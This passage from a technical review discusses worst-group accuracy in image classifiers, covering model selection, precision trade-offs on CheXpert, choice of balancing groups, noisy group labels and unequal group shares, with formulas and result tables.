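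Last-layer retraining added only 5 points with the largest pretraining collection, but 29 with the smallest. Stain jitter also added little to CLIP. The number of images is not all that matters, since the same design pretrained on 2.3 billion captioned images reached only 39.6% with standard training. On CheXpert, more pretraining raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.4% to 48.7%, perhaps because web pictures are of little help with X-rays.

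### Choosing a model without group labels

Developers usually save several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest average accuracy on validation data. When Yang and colleagues selected models this way, worst-group accuracy was on average 10.2 points below that of the best available version. On CheXpert the gap was 30.9 points. The results below, from the setting with group labels, show how this can happen.

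| Method on CheXpert | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Lowest precision of a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDAM | 90.1% | 36.4% | 47.5% | 0.860 |
| Standard training | 86.9% | 50.2% | 37.6% | 0.848 |
| LISA | 79.2% | 75.6% | 28.8% | 0.865 |
| Reweighting | 78.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 0.863 |

LDAM is a loss designed to favor rare classes, but here it produced the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy of the four. The task is to separate X-rays with no finding, about a tenth of the data, from all others. A model that never predicted "no finding" would be about 90% accurate, so selecting models by average accuracy favors those that neglect the rare class.

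A simple alternative is to select by accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels. This lost only 2.4 points on average across the 12 datasets and 0.4 on CheXpert. Selecting by AUROC lost 6.7 points.

Worst-class accuracy is still an average over the groups within a class. In the invented tumor-slide example from the introduction, pale tumors make up 5% of all patches but 10% of tumor patches. If accuracy on pale tumors rose by 20 points, accuracy on the tumor class would rise by only 2, and a loss of just over 2 points on dark tumors would cancel that gain. The rule should work best when the weak groups all belong to one class, as they often do under class imbalance.

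Selection can also go wrong when a developer plans to refit the last layer, because a network with low worst-group accuracy may still contain features that support a good classifier after refitting. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits a group-balanced final layer to every saved version before comparing them. Its average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for other methods that use the same group labels. Selection alone does not explain this gain, because the method also changes how the network learns its features, and most of the comparison figures come from other papers.

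### Higher worst-group accuracy can mean lower precision

Across the models of Yang and colleagues, higher worst-group accuracy went with less reliable confidence estimates and with lower precision in the worst class, meaning that a smaller fraction of the model's predictions of that class were correct. The CheXpert table shows the pattern for precision. Let $\pi$ be the share of X-rays with no finding, $r$ the fraction of them that the model recognizes, and $s$ the fraction of the other X-rays that it classifies correctly. Then

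$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)(1-s)}$$

With $\pi = 0.10$ and $r = s = 0.79$, roughly the values for the reweighted model, precision is 29%. About seven in ten of the X-rays that this model labels normal show a finding. A hospital that used the model to decide which images a radiologist can skip would miss many sick patients, despite the model's high worst-group accuracy.

The four models have almost the same AUROC, so they rank patients about equally well. Most of the difference in their worst-group accuracy therefore comes from where each model sets the threshold between the classes. As with CAMEL on the skin images, a developer could get much of the improvement by moving the threshold, without retraining. A threshold shift may also explain much of DFR's large gain on CheXpert.

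### Balancing the groups that cause the gap

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) varied the group definitions, which Yang and colleagues had taken as given. It starts with a real chest X-ray classifier that was less accurate for one sex. Earlier researchers had tried balancing the training data by sex and altering the image regions that differ between men and women, but neither helped. Later work found that the classifier used chest drains and heart-monitor wires as signs of disease, and that these objects were not equally common in men and women. The classifier was equally accurate for both sexes on test data balanced for these objects.

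Alloula and colleagues built four datasets with the same structure to study this under controlled conditions. In the X-ray version, a model has to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading attribute is a pacemaker. Pacemaker and diagnosis agree in 95% of the training images of one sex and 80% of those of the other, but are unrelated in the test images. Standard training gave 89.8% accuracy on data like the training set and 65.9% on the test set.

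The researchers then applied several methods to different groupings of the same data. The table shows accuracy by the second attribute (sex in the X-ray data), averaged over group DRO and resampling.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse group | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and diagnosis | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
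| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Pacemaker, sex and diagnosis | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

The gap between the sexes narrowed only when the groups combined pacemaker and diagnosis, and it was smallest when they also included sex. Balancing by sex alone or by pacemaker alone did not help, because the model still used the pacemaker as a sign of disease.

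Alloula and colleagues explain this by how closely each grouping can reproduce the test data. Sex, pacemaker and diagnosis divide the images into eight cells, each of which makes up an eighth of the test set. If $w_i$ is the share of cell $i$ in the training data after rebalancing, the distance from the test set is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8}\ln\frac{1/8}{w_i}$$

The distance is 0.527 before rebalancing. Men and women already have equal shares, and half of each sex has the diagnosis, so balancing by sex, or by sex and diagnosis, leaves every weight the same. Balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis reduces the distance to 0.113. Some distance remains because 80% of the images in which the pacemaker is misleading come from one sex. Balancing all eight combinations of sex, pacemaker and diagnosis reduces it to zero.

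Groupings with a smaller distance tended to have a higher AUROC, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value. But nearly all the distances are close to either 0.113 or 0.527, so the correlations mainly confirm that groupings that include both the misleading attribute and the label work better than the rest.

The paper also reports that a poor grouping can be worse than none. For group DRO and resampling, the average drops in the table are about a point, less than the variation between runs. The evidence of harm is stronger for a method that trains a network to remove information about group membership from its features. This method lowered AUROC by 0.14 when applied to the second attribute on one dataset.

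Splitting the right groups into smaller ones made little difference. In a dataset of online comments, balancing by specific mentions of men or women worked about as well as balancing by any mention of gender. A developer who is unsure which attribute matters can therefore include several, as long as every group still has enough examples.

The same reasoning applies to augmentation. In the original X-ray case, altering the anatomy of men and women failed because anatomy did not cause the gap. Adding or removing drains and wires would have addressed the shortcut directly. Outside such experiments, a developer may not know the cause or have labels for it. All four datasets contain a spurious correlation, so the results may not hold for gaps with other causes.

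### Mislabeled groups

Even the right groups are of limited use if many examples have the wrong group label. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) analyze this problem for last-layer retraining in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*. They compare reweighting (which they call upweighting) with subsampling (downsampling). With unlimited data, the two lead to the same classifier.

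Suppose the class labels are correct but a fraction $p$ of the examples have the wrong domain label. Let each of two rare groups have a true share $\alpha$ and each of two common groups a share of $\frac{1}{2}-\alpha$. The rare groups then appear to have a share of

$$(1-p)\,\alpha + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\alpha\right)$$

In the tumor-slide example, 50 of the 1,000 patches are pale tumors and 450 are dark tumors. If 10% of the stain labels are wrong, 45 pale tumors keep the correct label and 45 dark tumors are mislabeled as pale, so half of the patches labeled as pale tumors are actually dark. Downsampling every labeled group to 90 patches then produces a dataset in which about 13% of patches are truly pale tumors, instead of the intended 25%. With 5% of the labels wrong, the share would be 17%. A low error rate has such a large effect because there are nine times as many dark tumors as pale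 ones.

Under simplifying assumptions about the features, Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy falls steadily as noise increases, until at 50% noise, when the stain label is random, it equals that of standard training. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2025), in *Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy*, compare the two techniques for normally distributed features, with and without label noise. They also conclude that both depend heavily on correct group labels.

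Alloula and colleagues found more encouraging results. Performance dropped noticeably only when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, and even at 50% the worse group's accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 70.5% under standard training. Their noisy labels must still have carried some information at 50%, unlike labels assigned by coin toss.

Developers can also train without group labels. Stromberg and colleagues first train a final layer with a penalty on its weights so strong that the layer tends to keep only the easiest features, which are often spurious. They then treat the examples this layer misclassifies as the rare groups and give them more weight in a second round of training. On several datasets, this method beat methods that rely on group labels when only 5% of those labels were wrong. It still needs a small set of correctly labeled examples for choosing the settings.

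Such guesses do not always work. Yang and colleagues tested an earlier method that gives more weight to the examples a first model got wrong. Without group labels, it averaged 60.1%, almost the same as standard training.

### Unequal shares that work as well as equal ones

Most of these methods aim for equal group shares. Pan and colleagues ask whether anything else would do as well. In their model, an image has two features. One always indicates the label $y$, which is 1 or −1, and the other indicates an attribute such as stain. Both are normally distributed, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how clearly each can be read from the image. The classifier adds the features together, giving the attribute a relative weight of $\tau$, and adds a constant $b$ that favors one class. Its accuracy on a group is

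$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1 + c\,\tau\,m_2 + y\,b}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $c$ is 1 if the attribute agrees with the label and −1 if it disagrees. The group shares affect accuracy only through $\tau$ and $b$, which training sets to maximize accuracy on the training data.

Pan and colleagues set $m_1 = m_2 = 2$ and calculated adjusted accuracy, the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, for more than 100,000 combinations of group shares. Adjusted accuracy was 0.921 with equal shares, and a tenth of all combinations reached at least 0.918. The formula shows which kinds of imbalance matter, and the table applies it to the tumor slides.

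| Dark tumor | Pale normal | Pale tumor | Dark normal | Adjusted accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 32% | 32% | 18% | 18% | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | 87.7% | 78.7% |
| 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

In the last row, pale slides are rare but stain does not predict the diagnosis, so the model does not learn to use it and the result is identical to the one for equal shares. In the second row, a weak link between stain and diagnosis lowers adjusted accuracy by only 0.3 points but worst-group accuracy by 2.3. Combinations that nearly match balanced groups on average can therefore still be worse for the weakest group.

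The model has unlimited data and fixed features, so a group's rarity alone does no harm. Real networks also have to learn the features, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that attribute imbalance can then matter.

The formula also shows which change in the group shares would raise adjusted accuracy fastest. Pan and colleagues tested this on two image datasets with pasted backgrounds, a subset of CelebA, and a set of online comments. For each dataset, they trained models on 343 combinations of shares. Many unequal combinations matched or beat the balanced one.

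They then simulated collecting more data from three unequal starting points. After 15 steps, following the formula gave higher worst-group accuracy than moving straight toward equal shares in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 points. These are favorable cases, because the researchers chose starting points where the theory predicted a clear difference. At each starting point, one class made up at least 86% of the data.

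The formula can also set the target shares for resampling. On one of the pasted datasets, worst-group accuracy was 36.6% with oversampling to equal shares and 54.1% with oversampling to the formula's shares. The paper also reports a gain for undersampling, but its figures for ordinary undersampling can't be right, because the worst group's accuracy (83.7%) is higher than the mean over all groups (77.7%). In last-layer retraining, unequal shares preserved or improved worst-group accuracy for all four methods tested on Waterbirds and CelebA.

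To use the formula, a developer must first estimate $m_1$ and $m_2$ by training a model and measuring its accuracy in every group, which again requires group labels. The calculation also becomes much harder with more than a few attributes.

The model suggests that someone adding recolored or generated images should break the link between attribute and label before equalizing every group's share. If 90% of tumor patches are dark but 10% of normal patches are, a developer could recolor normal patches until 90% of them are dark too. That would remove the shortcut without adding any pale tumors, although a real network might still need more pale tumors to learn what they look like.
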